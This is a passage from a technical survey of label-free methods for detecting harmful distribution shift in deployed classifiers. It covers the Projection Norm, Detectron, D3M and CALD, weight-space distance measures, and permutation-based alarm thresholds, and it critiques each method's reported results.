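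They compared the method with five other predictors of error. Three use the network's outputs: average confidence, the entropy of the predicted probabilities, and the thresholded confidence of Garg and colleagues, which is the share of inputs whose confidence is below a cut-off chosen on source data. Another measures how often two separately trained networks disagree. The last measures how accurately a network recognises that an image has been rotated. The table gives $R^2$ for each measure, averaged over networks. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in true error across target sets that a straight-line fit to the measure explains.

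| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Norm | 0.935 | 0.972 | 0.603 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.913 | 0.939 | 0.522 |
| Entropy | 0.915 | 0.888 | 0.516 |
| Average confidence | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.505 |
| Disagreement | 0.734 | 0.928 | 0.409 |
| Rotation | 0.816 | 0.866 | – |

The Projection Norm had the highest average on each task. Its lead on CIFAR-10 was small, though, and the three output-based measures did better for VGG11. On CIFAR-100 its advantage came mainly from severe corruptions. The output-based measures often underestimated errors above 40%, while the Projection Norm remained accurate at errors of 90%. Its mistakes were almost uncorrelated with those of the other methods, whose mistakes were strongly correlated with each other. Averaging it with thresholded confidence raised $R^2$ for one network from 0.978 to 0.982.

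These figures measure how well a line fits once the error rates are known. To convert a distance into an error rate, an operator first has to fit that line using labelled data sets with known shifts, then assume that the real shift follows it. The corruption experiments test this assumption only within one family of shifts.

The method also needs a lot of target inputs. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, $R^2$ was 0.978 with 10,000 images, 0.942 with 1,000, and 0.466 with 100. Training for 200 steps worked nearly as well as training for 1,000.

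Yu and colleagues report two kinds of failure. When they divided the CIFAR-100 test images into five groups of classes by difficulty, the Projection Norm usually predicted too high an error. This division is a form of label shift, and the Projection Norm responds to any difference in the data, including differences that make the task easier. It also failed on adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations calculated to make the network fail. For the largest alterations, the true error was 100%, but the Projection Norm, calibrated on the ordinary corruptions, predicted 28%, and the other methods they calibrated for comparison predicted less than zero. For the smallest alterations, the Projection Norm was the least accurate method, predicting 7% when the true error was 31% and average confidence predicted 19%.

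### Why true labels gave worse predictions

The Projection Norm predicted error less well when Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the copy in step 2 on the true labels of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ fell for every network, from 0.980 to 0.833 for ResNet18, from 0.972 to 0.813 for ResNet50, and from 0.982 to 0.870 for VGG11. If the Projection Norm measured the weight change that the target data require, true labels should have improved its predictions.

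Yu and colleagues conclude that pseudo-labels are essential to the method, but do not explain why. Part of the reason may be that, with true labels, the distance does not depend on the deployed classifier's predictions, because one copy learns from labelled source images and the other from labelled target images. With pseudo-labels, the deployed classifier's mistakes affect the second copy. For instance, a network that assigns most blurred images to a few classes would give that copy a simpler task, so it would probably learn different weights. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

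The true-label version doesn't measure the needed weight change either. In the linear example it gives $\sqrt{b^2 + c^2}$ instead of $|c|$, because it starts from zero and loses the weight $b$, which the target data don't constrain. Gradient descent from the deployed weights on true target labels would keep $b$ and give exactly $|c|$. None of the Projection Norm experiments started from the deployed weights, so they don't show how well the needed weight change itself predicts error.

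The Projection Norm responds to changes in the inputs and in how the deployed classifier labels them. It can therefore detect covariate shift even where the source and target inputs don't overlap and density-ratio refitting fails. It may also respond when a well-specified classifier already has the right weights. It does not respond to concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If the operator uses the deployed weights as the reference, computing the distance requires only those weights, the pre-trained weights and the target inputs. To judge whether the distance is unusually large, the operator needs to compare it with distances computed from samples of source data, using the same number of inputs and training steps.

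## Testing how freely the weights can change on unlabelled data

An operator can also train a copy of the deployed classifier to disagree with the pseudo-labels on the target inputs while still fitting the labelled source data. If the copy does both, the source data are compatible with two different sets of target predictions and give little reason to trust the deployed classifier's predictions. If it fails, the source data and the form of the classifier together determine the target predictions, which may still be wrong.

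### Freedom and need

Write $D_T$ for the largest share of target inputs on which such a copy can disagree with the deployed classifier, when its source error may be at most $\epsilon$:

$$D_T = \max_{\theta:\; R_S(f_\theta)\, \le\, \epsilon}\; P_T\big[f_\theta(x) \neq f_{\theta_0}(x)\big]$$

$D_T$ measures how much freedom the source data leave the weights to change. The needed weight change measures how far the deployed weights are from a best fit to the target. Either can be zero when the other is large.

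In the three-value example, each value has its own weight and the source contains no 2s. If the third weight is 3, the classifier predicts a positive label for every 2. Changing the weight to −3 reverses those predictions without affecting the source fit. The weight can change this freely even if 3 is the right value, in which case the needed weight change is zero.

The straight-line classifier of Hinder and colleagues is the opposite case. It is the only straight line that fits the source perfectly, so with $\epsilon = 0$ it has no freedom to change. Yet it must reverse its answers on the target.

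The error can also rise when the weights can't change freely. When the clinic's booking line favours callers with a fever, the error rises from 10% to 17%. A copy that reversed the classifier's predictions for feverish patients would have a source error of 20%, so a tolerance of a few points rules it out.

Under pure covariate shift, a test of how freely the weights can change responds mainly to target inputs that are missing or rare in the source data. Like any method without target labels, it misses concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged.

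### How the Detectron works

The Detectron, the test that Ginsberg and colleagues developed, searches for disagreement by training:

1. Copy the deployed classifier and fine-tune the copy on the labelled source data and the unlabelled target sample together. The source examples have the ordinary log loss, and the target examples have a disagreement loss.
2. Stop after a fixed number of passes through the data (ten for the photographs in the main experiments), or earlier if accuracy on separate source examples drops by more than five points.
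3. Remove the target examples on which the copy now disagrees with the deployed classifier, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Train up to five copies in this way.
4. Compute the disagreement rate, which is the share of the target sample that has been removed.
5. Run the same procedure on 100 random samples of held-out source inputs, each as large as the target sample. Raise an alarm if the target's disagreement rate is above the 95th percentile of the source rates.

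With $N$ possible labels, and $g_c(x)$ for the probability that the copy gives to label $c$, the disagreement loss is

$$\tilde\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \,\neq\, f(x)} \log g_c(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the deployed classifier's prediction. Ginsberg and colleagues chose this over simply maximising the ordinary loss, which has no upper limit and makes training unstable. With two labels, the loss amounts to flipping the pseudo-label. With more, it favours uncertainty over a definite alternative. Suppose there are three labels and the deployed classifier predicts the third. A copy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. One that confidently picks the first label, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, has a loss of 2.31, about the same as one that still gives the third label 0.8 and splits the rest evenly.

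For a target sample of $m$ examples, the training objective multiplies each disagreement loss by $1/(m+1)$, so disagreeing on the whole target sample should be worth less than getting one more source example right. This argument is only a guide because it counts examples, whereas the losses depend on log-probabilities. The check on source accuracy in step 2 is therefore necessary.

Calibration is just as necessary, because a large network trained for long enough can memorise any small sample, shifted or not. The disagreement rate then reaches 100% on both source and target samples, and the test has no power. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the rate on source samples is around 50%. In one experiment with 100 images, each copy trained on a single batch, and ten batches in total were enough to separate shifted from unshifted samples almost perfectly.

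They also propose a version based on entropy. For each input, it averages the probabilities from the deployed classifier and all the copies, then computes the entropy of that average. It tests whether these entropies are distributed differently for target inputs than for source inputs. As before, the calibration runs set the threshold. This version uses more information than a count of disagreements, which can take only eleven values in a sample of ten.

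Neither version measures how far the weights moved. The Detectron also works with decision trees, which have no weights to adjust by gradient steps. For trees, the operator adds each target example to the training data once for every label other than the pseudo-label.

### Results with ten to 50 target examples

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts that they had confirmed to be harmful. A ResNet18's accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that other researchers collected to resemble the original. On Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images, accuracy at recognising cancer fell from 93% to 81% when the images came from a different hospital. The third data set records patients tested for heart disease, with Cleveland and Hungary as the source and Switzerland and Long Beach as the target.

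The table gives the power of each test at a false-alarm rate of 5%, measured on 100 random target samples of each size. The seven baselines include tests on the inputs and ensembles of networks trained separately, with no training to disagree. The last column shows the highest power that any baseline reached in each row.

| | Target examples | Detectron (entropy) | Detectron (disagreement) | Best baseline |
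|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 35% | 37% | 33% |
| | 20 | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| | 50 | 92% | 83% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| | 20 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| | 50 | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 45% | 24% | 15% |
| | 20 | 88% | 57% | 51% |
| | 50 | 100% | 82% | 98% |

The claim that ten examples can be enough holds for Camelyon17. On CIFAR-10.1, the Detectron missed the shift in almost two-thirds of the samples of ten, and its lead over the best baseline was within sampling error. It still did much better there than the Projection Norm, which needed about 500 images to reach a power of 99%. The heart disease comparison is harder to interpret because the Detectron used boosted decision trees while most of the baselines used a small neural network.

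All three shifts lowered performance, so these experiments don't show whether the Detectron also raises an alarm when a shift is harmless. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only when the inputs have not shifted at all. Results on CIFAR-10.1 give some evidence that the copies tend to disagree with the deployed network where it is wrong. The network was more accurate on the images that no copy had contradicted, and its accuracy on them rose as more copies removed images.

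Ginsberg and colleagues define a shift as harmful if there is a set of classifiers that all fit the source well but disagree with each other more often on the target than on the source. The definition doesn't include the deployed classifier's error, so a shift can meet it without raising that error. They also trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. It was almost equally accurate at every angle they tested between −5 and 85 degrees, including angles absent from the training data. A useful detector should not flag those angles, but they did not report running the Detectron on them.

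Whether the test misses a shift depends on how flexible the classifier is. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points separated by a quadratic curve and two shifts, one to nearby inputs and one to distant inputs. Straight-line classifiers that fit the source data cannot disagree on either shift. Quadratic classifiers can disagree only on the distant inputs, and higher-degree polynomials can disagree on both. Ginsberg and colleagues argue that a classifier too simple for its task would usually do badly on source data too, so developers would be unlikely to deploy it. This argument does not apply to the straight-line classifier of Hinder and colleagues, which made no errors on its source data.

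### D3M and sampled predictions

The Detectron needs the labelled source data and several short training runs each time it tests a new target sample. A hospital may not be able to keep patient records where it runs the classifier. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the training runs with random sampling in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, and called their method D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring).

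D3M requires a network whose last layer is Bayesian, which means that it outputs a normal distribution for each label's score instead of a single number. The developer trains this layer together with the rest of the network. The deployed prediction $\bar y_i$ for input $i$ is the label with the highest average probability. To test $m$ inputs, D3M draws $K$ sets of scores, converts them to probabilities, and draws a random label $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ from each. The statistic is the highest disagreement rate among the $K$ sets:

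$$\phi = \max_{k \le K}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\big]$$

Before deployment, the developer computes $\phi$ on many samples of held-out source inputs and stores the values. The test raises an alarm if $\phi$ on the target inputs exceeds a high percentile of the stored values. After deployment, the operator needs only the network, the stored values and the target inputs to run the test.

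Only the last layer varies, so most sampled scores give the same prediction as the deployed classifier. To compensate, Nguyen and colleagues divide the scores by an adjustable constant, the temperature, convert them to probabilities, and draw labels at random from those probabilities. This makes $\phi$ largely a measure of average uncertainty, so a confident mistake on a target input would hardly raise it. D3M draws the scores for each input independently, so one set of draws does not correspond to a single alternative classifier. If the average chance of drawing a different label is 20%, the disagreement rates on 50 inputs have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of at most 6 points, and the highest rate among 100 sets of draws is typically about 34%.

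With ten target examples, D3M's power was 40% on CIFAR-10.1, 89% on Camelyon17 and 38% on heart disease. With 50, it was 74%, 99% and 69%. These figures are close to those for the disagreement version of the Detectron, but D3M's varied much more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart disease at 50 examples. The comparison may favour D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues state a false-alarm rate of 10%, while their figures for the Detectron are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%.

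Nguyen and colleagues tested a harmless shift by training a network on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then applying it to records from later half-years. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the target data, performance fell, and D3M and the baselines all detected the change.

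Their theory concerns an idealised version that searches all classifiers with a low source error. It assumes covariate shift and labels that the input fully determines, which excludes cases like the clinic. If $\xi$ is the largest increase in disagreement from source to target, then

$$\xi = \mathrm{TV} - 2\eta$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between any set of inputs' probability under the source and its probability under the target. The term $\eta$ measures how far the permitted classifiers fall short of the best possible rule for agreeing on the source and disagreeing on the target. For very flexible classifiers, $\eta$ can be close to zero, and the test then responds to almost any change in the inputs, as an input-based test does.

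Nguyen and colleagues also try to prove that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a higher error. They require the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between source and target, plus a margin. No probability can differ between source and target by more than the total variation distance, so a real shift can never meet this condition. The evidence linking disagreement to error therefore comes from the experiments.

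### Generating weights that disagree

Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, come closest to the idea of needed weight change. They argue that modern networks tolerate many changes in the inputs, so a detector should test whether predicting on the new data requires different weights. However, their detector again measures disagreement.

The method trains many copies of a classifier in the ordinary way and saves their weights at intervals. It then trains a generative model to turn random numbers into new sets of weights that resemble the saved ones and work about as well. To test a target sample, it fine-tunes this generator with a reward that is high when the generated classifier fits the source data and disagrees on the target. It fine-tunes a second generator in the same way on held-out source inputs, then compares the disagreement rates or entropies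 of the two generators' classifiers.

If $p(\theta)$ is the original distribution of generated weights and $r(\theta)$ is the reward, the ideal result of fine-tuning is

$$p^*(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\, e^{r(\theta)}$$

The new distribution can make some weights more common, but it cannot produce weights that the original generator never would. This restricts the search to weights like those that ordinary training finds. When Saragih and colleagues tried to turn a generator of CIFAR-10 classifiers into one for STL-10, another set of photographs, the restriction was tight enough that the generated classifiers were often only slightly better than randomly initialised networks.

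On CIFAR-10.1, the entropy version had a power of 47% with 10 target examples, 93% with 20 and 100% with 50. On Camelyon17, its power was 100%, 0% and 24% at the same sample sizes. A sound test should gain power with more data, so the drop on Camelyon17 suggests that the thresholds were unstable. The disagreement version was steadier, with power between 40% and 73% across both data sets.

Generating weights beat the Detectron in most of the comparisons, but the Detectron did far worse in these experiments than in the original ones. Its power on Camelyon17 was between 0% and 50%, whereas Ginsberg and colleagues had reported 96% to 100%. Until someone explains the difference, the experiments are weak evidence that generating weights works better than fine-tuning them.

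### Tabular foundation models

The methods so far rely on weights fitted to the source data. But developers train tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL only once, on millions of synthetic tables. An operator then gives the network labelled source rows as input, along with the rows to classify, and it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. The weights are the same for every task, so a distance between source-fitted and target-fitted weights has no direct meaning.

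*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Detectron's disagreement loss to these models. Its detector, CALD (calibrated anchor-loss disagreement), sets aside some labelled source rows as an anchor. It then fine-tunes the decoder, the last part of the network, for 50 steps to lower the sum of the ordinary log loss on the anchor and the disagreement loss on the unlabelled batch. The statistic is the final anchor loss, which measures how much this training has damaged the fit to the source data. The Detectron instead limits that damage and measures the disagreement.

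An alarm means that the anchor loss is unusually low. If the batch resembles the anchor, contradicting the predictions on one pulls the decoder away from the right answers on the other. If the batch is very different, the decoder can pursue both aims at once. For a learning rate $\eta$, the change in the anchor loss in one step is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{anchor}} \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_a \rVert^2 - \eta\,\langle g_a, g_e \rangle$$

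where $g_a$ is the gradient of the anchor loss and $g_e$ that of the disagreement loss. If $g_a$ has length 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, the anchor loss falls by 0.01 when the gradients are perpendicular. When they conflict and their inner product is −0.8, it falls by only 0.002.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that the expected anchor loss is lower under a sufficiently extreme shift, but the condition their proof requires did not hold on any of the ten data sets where they checked it. Direct measurements support the mechanism better, since the gradients conflicted less on shifted batches than on source batches in nine of the ten data sets.

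The main experiments cover 14 data sets, including images and text that other networks had converted into numerical features. On seven of them, accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which the researchers count as harmful. They compared CALD with 15 methods that need no fine-tuning, but not with the Detectron or D3M. The table gives average results for some of these methods, with batches of 128 rows and thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted data.

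| | Alarms on the seven harmful shifts | Alarms on the seven benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Confidence in the predicted label | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth (a score based on gradients) | 76% | 36% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| MMD (a two-sample test) | 94% | 83% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe CALD as the only method that does well on most harmful and most benign shifts, but that depends on what counts as doing well. Simple confidence detected the harmful shifts just as often as the better version of CALD. It also raised no alarm more than half the time on five of the seven benign shifts, compared with four for CALD with TabICL and three with TabPFN. CALD's clearest advantage was on census income data, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points and CALD never raised an alarm, while 12 of the 15 other methods did every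 time.

The flexibility of the decoder seems to matter here too. TabICL's decoder is roughly ten times as large as TabPFN's, and CALD detected the change of hospital in Camelyon17 every time with TabICL but only 19% of the time with TabPFN.

With 50 calibration batches, CALD's guaranteed limit on false alarms is about 7% if the operator fixes all settings in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover the main results, because the researchers used known shifted data to choose the learning rate for each data set. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar average performance.

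It also doesn't cover benign shifts, and Nguyen and colleagues explain why CALD cannot avoid alarms on them. Under covariate shift, accuracy changes only if the target contains more or fewer of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but the gradients also respond to changes among the inputs it gets right. On bank marketing data, CALD raised an alarm at least 98% of the time, and these alarms count as false in the table. However, accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the cut-off, so an operator might well have wanted the warning.

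## Choosing a distance and an alarm threshold for neural networks

A detector that measures how far a network's weights have moved is affected by how those weights are arranged, unlike the disagreement tests, which compare predictions. Very different weights can give identical predictions, and training moves the weights even when the data have not shifted. An operator has to choose a distance that excludes as much of this irrelevant movement as possible, then set a threshold that allows for the rest.

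### Different weights with the same predictions

A hidden unit in a neural network multiplies each input by an incoming weight, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two units, with incoming weights of 1 and 5 and outgoing weights of 2 and −1. Swapping the units gives incoming weights of 5 and 1 and outgoing weights of −1 and 2. The predictions stay the same, but the Euclidean distance between the original and swapped weights is 7.07. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives a short proof that reordering hidden units in this way never changes a two-layer network's function.

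Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weight by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 cancels this. The weights can therefore move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), a distance of 9.04, without changing any prediction. Larger factors increase this distance without limit.

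Rescaling also changes how far the weights must move to produce a given effect. Raising the unit's output by 20% requires moving the weights by 0.135 from (1, 1), but by only 0.02 from (10, 0.1). A threshold that works for one network may therefore be useless for another that makes the same predictions.

The needed weight change is the distance to the nearest best-fitting weights, so these symmetries don't affect its definition. They matter because training finds one best fit, which may not be the nearest. Checking every order of the units is impractical because even ten units have 3.6 million orders. The effect of rescaling is easier to remove. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) normalises the weights before comparing networks, and *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses the path-lifting, which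 is built from products of the weights along each path through the network. Rescaling a path's weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) leaves their product at 1, but swapping units still changes which path each product belongs to.

Comparing the overall distribution of weights avoids the problem of unit order, but it can also hide the effect of the data. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters*, collected more than half a billion small image filters from 391 trained networks, hoping to use them to study shifts in image data. But among networks of the same family trained for the same kind of task, the filter distributions differed very little and mostly did not depend on the training images. These preliminary results suggest that comparing weight distributions would miss many shifts.

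### Movement without a shift

Two training runs on the same data usually end at different weights, because a random seed determines the order of the examples and any random alterations to them. Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, measured this for CLIP ViT-B/32, an image network pre-trained on captioned pictures. They fine-tuned 50 copies on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the seed. The copies' distances from the average of all 50 had a mean of 13.133 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The copies lay in almost perpendicular directions from that average, so any two were nearly 19 apart.

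In this setting, a distance of about 19 would therefore not by itself indicate a shift, though a distance of 20 might be strong evidence of one. If a shift moved the average by 3 in a direction unrelated to the seed noise, the distance between two copies would rise only from about 18.8 to 19.0, but that rise could still be many times the standard deviation. However, all 50 copies learned from the same photographs, while a detector adapts each copy to a different sample, which adds variation that the figure of 0.004 doesn't include.

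Averaging the weights of several copies reduces the seed noise. In the same experiment, an average of five copies was only 5.63 from the centre. An operator could adapt five copies to the target and average them before measuring the distance, which would take five times the compute. Averaging would not reduce the noise from having few target examples.

The learning rate and the number of training steps matter too. When the loss is quadratic with curvature $h$ in some direction, $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ cover this share of the distance to the minimum:

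$$1 - (1 - \eta h)^t$$

With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, 100 training steps make 63% of the needed change. Doubling either the number of steps or the learning rate raises this to 87%. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the original 100 steps make only 1% of the change. A short training run therefore mostly measures changes in directions where the curvature is high.

*WaXup* (2026) concerns a tool that takes fine-tuned weights as input. It counts a different learning rate, number of steps or subset of the data as a shift in the distribution of those weights.

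### A common starting point

The simplest remedy is to start every copy from the same weights, as Yu and colleagues did for the Projection Norm. The units then begin in the same order and at the same scale. Rescaling a unit does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and small gradient steps hardly rescale the units. Large steps, a penalty on the weights, or an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight can still rescale them.

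If the copy starts from the deployed network's weights and is trained on target labels, the distance between weights estimates the needed change, though stopping training early usually makes the estimate too low. If the copy starts from the pre-trained network instead, the distance doesn't measure the needed change, as the linear example for the Projection Norm showed.

### Measuring only the last layer

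An operator can freeze the earlier layers and refit only the last one, which is then a logistic regression on fixed features. Hidden units can no longer change order or scale. One symmetry remains, because adding the same vector to every label's last-layer weights leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average weight vector over labels from each label's weights before measuring the distance removes this symmetry.

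Refitting the last layer also takes little compute. A ResNet18 with ten labels has about 11 million weights, but only 5,130 of them are in the last layer, and the operator needs to compute the features of each input only once.

Last-layer distance may be less noisy as well. If $l$ is the distance that fine-tuning moves a layer's weights, and $\theta$ is the angle between the movements of two copies with different seeds, then Jang and colleagues show that the squared distance of each copy from the average is

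$$l^2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

Seed noise makes up half of the squared movement at an angle of 60 degrees, but only 13% at 30 degrees. In experiments that trained all the layers, angles were smaller in the final classifier layer than in most of the network's middle layers. This result may not carry over exactly to a network whose earlier layers are frozen.

This distance measures only the change that a simpler classifier needs. It can detect a change needed in the earlier layers only if refitting the last layer partly compensates for it, and the affected layers vary from shift to shift.

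### Scaling by the Fisher information

The Fisher-scaled distance gives more importance to weight changes that have more effect on the predictions:

$$d_F = \sqrt{(\theta - \theta_0)^\top\, \mathcal{I}_T\, (\theta - \theta_0)}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_T$ is the Fisher information matrix at the deployed weights $\theta_0$, averaged over target inputs. Computing it needs no target labels, because its definition uses labels drawn from the classifier's own probabilities. For the ReLU unit, suppose the inputs are positive with a mean square of 1, and the output predicts a number with noise of variance 1.

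| Incoming and outgoing weight | Effect on the output | Plain distance | Fisher-scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) | None | 9.04 | 8.10 |
| (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.909) | None | 0.135 | 0.009 |
| (1, 1) to (1.095, 1.095) | 20% larger | 0.135 | 0.191 |
| (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.12) | 20% larger | 0.020 | 0.200 |

For small weight changes, the Fisher-scaled distance is close to zero when the output stays the same and about 0.2 when the output grows by 20%, whatever the scale of the weights. It fails for the large rescaling in the first row because the Fisher matrix describes only changes near the deployed weights. A common starting point is therefore still necessary.

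The full matrix for a ResNet18 would have more than 100 trillion entries, but the operator doesn't have to build it. For each target input, the operator can draw a label from the classifier's probabilities, take the inner product of the score vector and the weight change, and square it. The average of these squares estimates $d_F^2$. Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix takes less computation but loses much of the benefit. In the second row of the table, this approximation gives 0.135 again.

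The distance depends on which inputs the matrix is averaged over. In the earlier example of a classifier with one weight per value, the source had no 2s, and the third weight was 3 when it should have been 0. Correcting this weight gives a distance of zero if the matrix is averaged over the source inputs, but 0.45 if it is averaged over the target inputs, half of which are 2s.

For small changes, $d_F^2$ is about twice the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, so it measures how much the predictions change. Weight changes that do not affect any target prediction add nothing to it.

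### Comparing predictions instead

The operator can also compare the two networks' predictions on the target inputs directly, using either the disagreement rate or the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted probabilities. If the probability of a label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the predicted label stays the same, so the disagreement is zero, but the divergence is 0.23.

Neither measure depends on the order or scale of the units, and both can compare networks with different architectures. But they don't measure weights, so a copy could score zero even if its weights had changed a lot.

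Memorisation inflates the difference on the inputs used to train the copy. Ginsberg and colleagues considered training on half of the target sample and measuring disagreement on the other half, but this leaves too few examples when the sample is small.

### Calibrating with source samples

The same kind of calibration works for any of these distances:

1. Choose the distance, the starting weights, the learning rate, the number of steps and the target sample size $m$ before looking at the result for the target.
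2. Set aside source examples that played no part in training the deployed network. The network fits its own training examples unusually well, so adapting to them would probably move the weights less and make the threshold too low.
3. Draw $B$ samples of $m$ examples from this set. Adapt a fresh copy of the network to each with a new seed, and record the distances $D_1, \dots, D_B$.
4. Adapt another copy to the target sample in exactly the same way, and record its distance $D_T$. If the target copy learns from pseudo-labels, so must the source copies.
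5. Compute the p-value from the rank of the target's distance:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : D_b \ge D_T\}}{B + 1}$$

Without a shift, the target's distance is another draw from the same distribution as the source distances. With 19 source runs, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so exceeding them all gives $p = 0.05$. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains why the formula adds 1 to both counts. Without this correction, the p-value would be zero, implying far more certainty than 19 runs can provide.

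The argument requires independent source samples, and 19 samples of 500 examples each require 9,500 held-out examples if none is reused. If the samples overlap, they resemble each other more than they resemble a new sample. For a distance that behaves like a sample average, drawing many samples from a set only twice as large as each sample raises a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% to about 17%. With a set ten times as large as each sample, the rate is about 7%.

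Barber and Ramdas (2026, *Monte Carlo testing*) study a related problem in which an analyst generates the comparison samples from the observed data. They show that the false-alarm rate can then far exceed its nominal value, and prove that under one condition it is at most double that value. Their bound does not cover overlapping source samples, which depend on each other but not on the target.

### How many source runs to use

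More runs generally make the test more powerful, but adding a single run can make it less powerful. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, prove that the power of permutation tests rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as the number of permutations $B$ grows. They recommend choosing $B$ so that $(B+1)\alpha$ is a whole number, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate. The same counting applies to the runs here. At a 5% false-alarm rate, suitable numbers are 19, 39, 59 and so on. With 20 runs, the target must exceed all 20, which is harder than exceeding 19.

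Suppose a shift gives a distance that only 2% of unshifted samples would reach. The chance of an alarm at the 5% level is then 68% with 19 runs, 67% with 20, 82% with 39, and 95% with 99.

The largest of 19 distances is a poor estimate of the 95th percentile. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that this kind of test still has the right false-alarm rate. That rate is an average over repeated calibrations. An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold has a 14% chance of a false-alarm rate above 10%. With 199 runs and the tenth-largest distance as the threshold, that chance is below 1%.

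### What the threshold controls under covariate shift

This calibration tests whether the target data come from the source distribution, but the needed weight change can be zero even when they do not. For example, the operator might refit a well-specified linear regression with one weight on labelled target examples. If covariate shift halves the spread of the inputs, the best-fitting weight stays the same, but the standard error of the refitted weight doubles. The plain distance then exceeds its 5% threshold 33% of the time.

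The Fisher-scaled distance avoids this if the operator computes the Fisher matrix from target inputs. When the spread of the inputs halves, $d_F$ multiplies the weight change by half as much, and the alarm rate stays at 5%. This correction is exact only for a well-specified model with constant noise, but it is a strong reason to prefer the Fisher-scaled distance for testing whether the best-fitting weights have changed.

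An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has become less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that CALD raised alarms on benign shifts.

### When to stop training

Stopping after a fixed number of steps is safest, because the distance grows with training. Jang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned copies were consistent with each other only when compared at the same step. The operator should also keep the learning rate and any penalty fixed. Wu and Apley likewise advise using the deployed model's settings for every refit in their bootstrap.

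A stopping rule that depends on the data can still give the right false-alarm rate if the source runs follow it too, but it may reduce power. Suppose training stops when accuracy on held-out source examples falls by five points. A strongly shifted target may cause this fall sooner, so training would stop earlier and the copy's weights would move a shorter distance.

Longer training does not always separate source from target better. In one experiment by Ginsberg and colleagues, the gap between the disagreement rates was largest after about 50 batches, then shrank. When Saragih and colleagues fine-tuned their weight generator, separation was also best after about 50 rounds, and performance then fluctuated, especially on the tissue images of Camelyon17. An operator who watches the target's distance and stops when it looks largest must do the same in every source run, or the p-value will be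 too small.

### Repeated tests and computing cost

An operator who tests a new batch every week can keep the probability of any false alarm in a year to at most 5% by raising an alarm only when the p-value is at most 5%/52, or about 0.001. The smallest possible p-value with $B$ source runs is $1/(B+1)$, so this threshold requires at least 1,039 source runs.

A rule that takes less computation is to raise an alarm only when two separate batches in a row exceed the threshold. With 19 stored source runs, the probability that two given unshifted batches both exceed all of them is 1 in 210. It would be 1 in 400 if each batch had its own 19 runs, but the batches share a threshold, so if it happens to be too low, both are more likely to exceed it. The rule also delays every true alarm by at least one batch.

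Most of the computation happens before deployment, because calibration uses only source data. If each adaptation takes 200 training steps, 99 source runs take 19,800 steps, and each new target batch takes 200 more. The source runs are independent, so an operator with enough machines can do them all at once, and needs to store only the 99 distances. The operator has to repeat the calibration whenever the deployed network or the batch size changes. A smaller batch gives a noisier refit and usually a larger distance, so a threshold calibrated on larger batches would cause too many alarms.

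## Comparing weight-based detectors with tests on the inputs

An input-based test checks whether source and target inputs, or fixed features of them, have the same distribution. It doesn't require target labels or retraining the deployed classifier, so it is the obvious alternative to a weight-based detector. Under covariate shift, it tests for the change in the inputs directly, while a weight-based detector tests for a change in the weights the classifier needs, which the shift may not cause.

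### Tests that ignore the classifier

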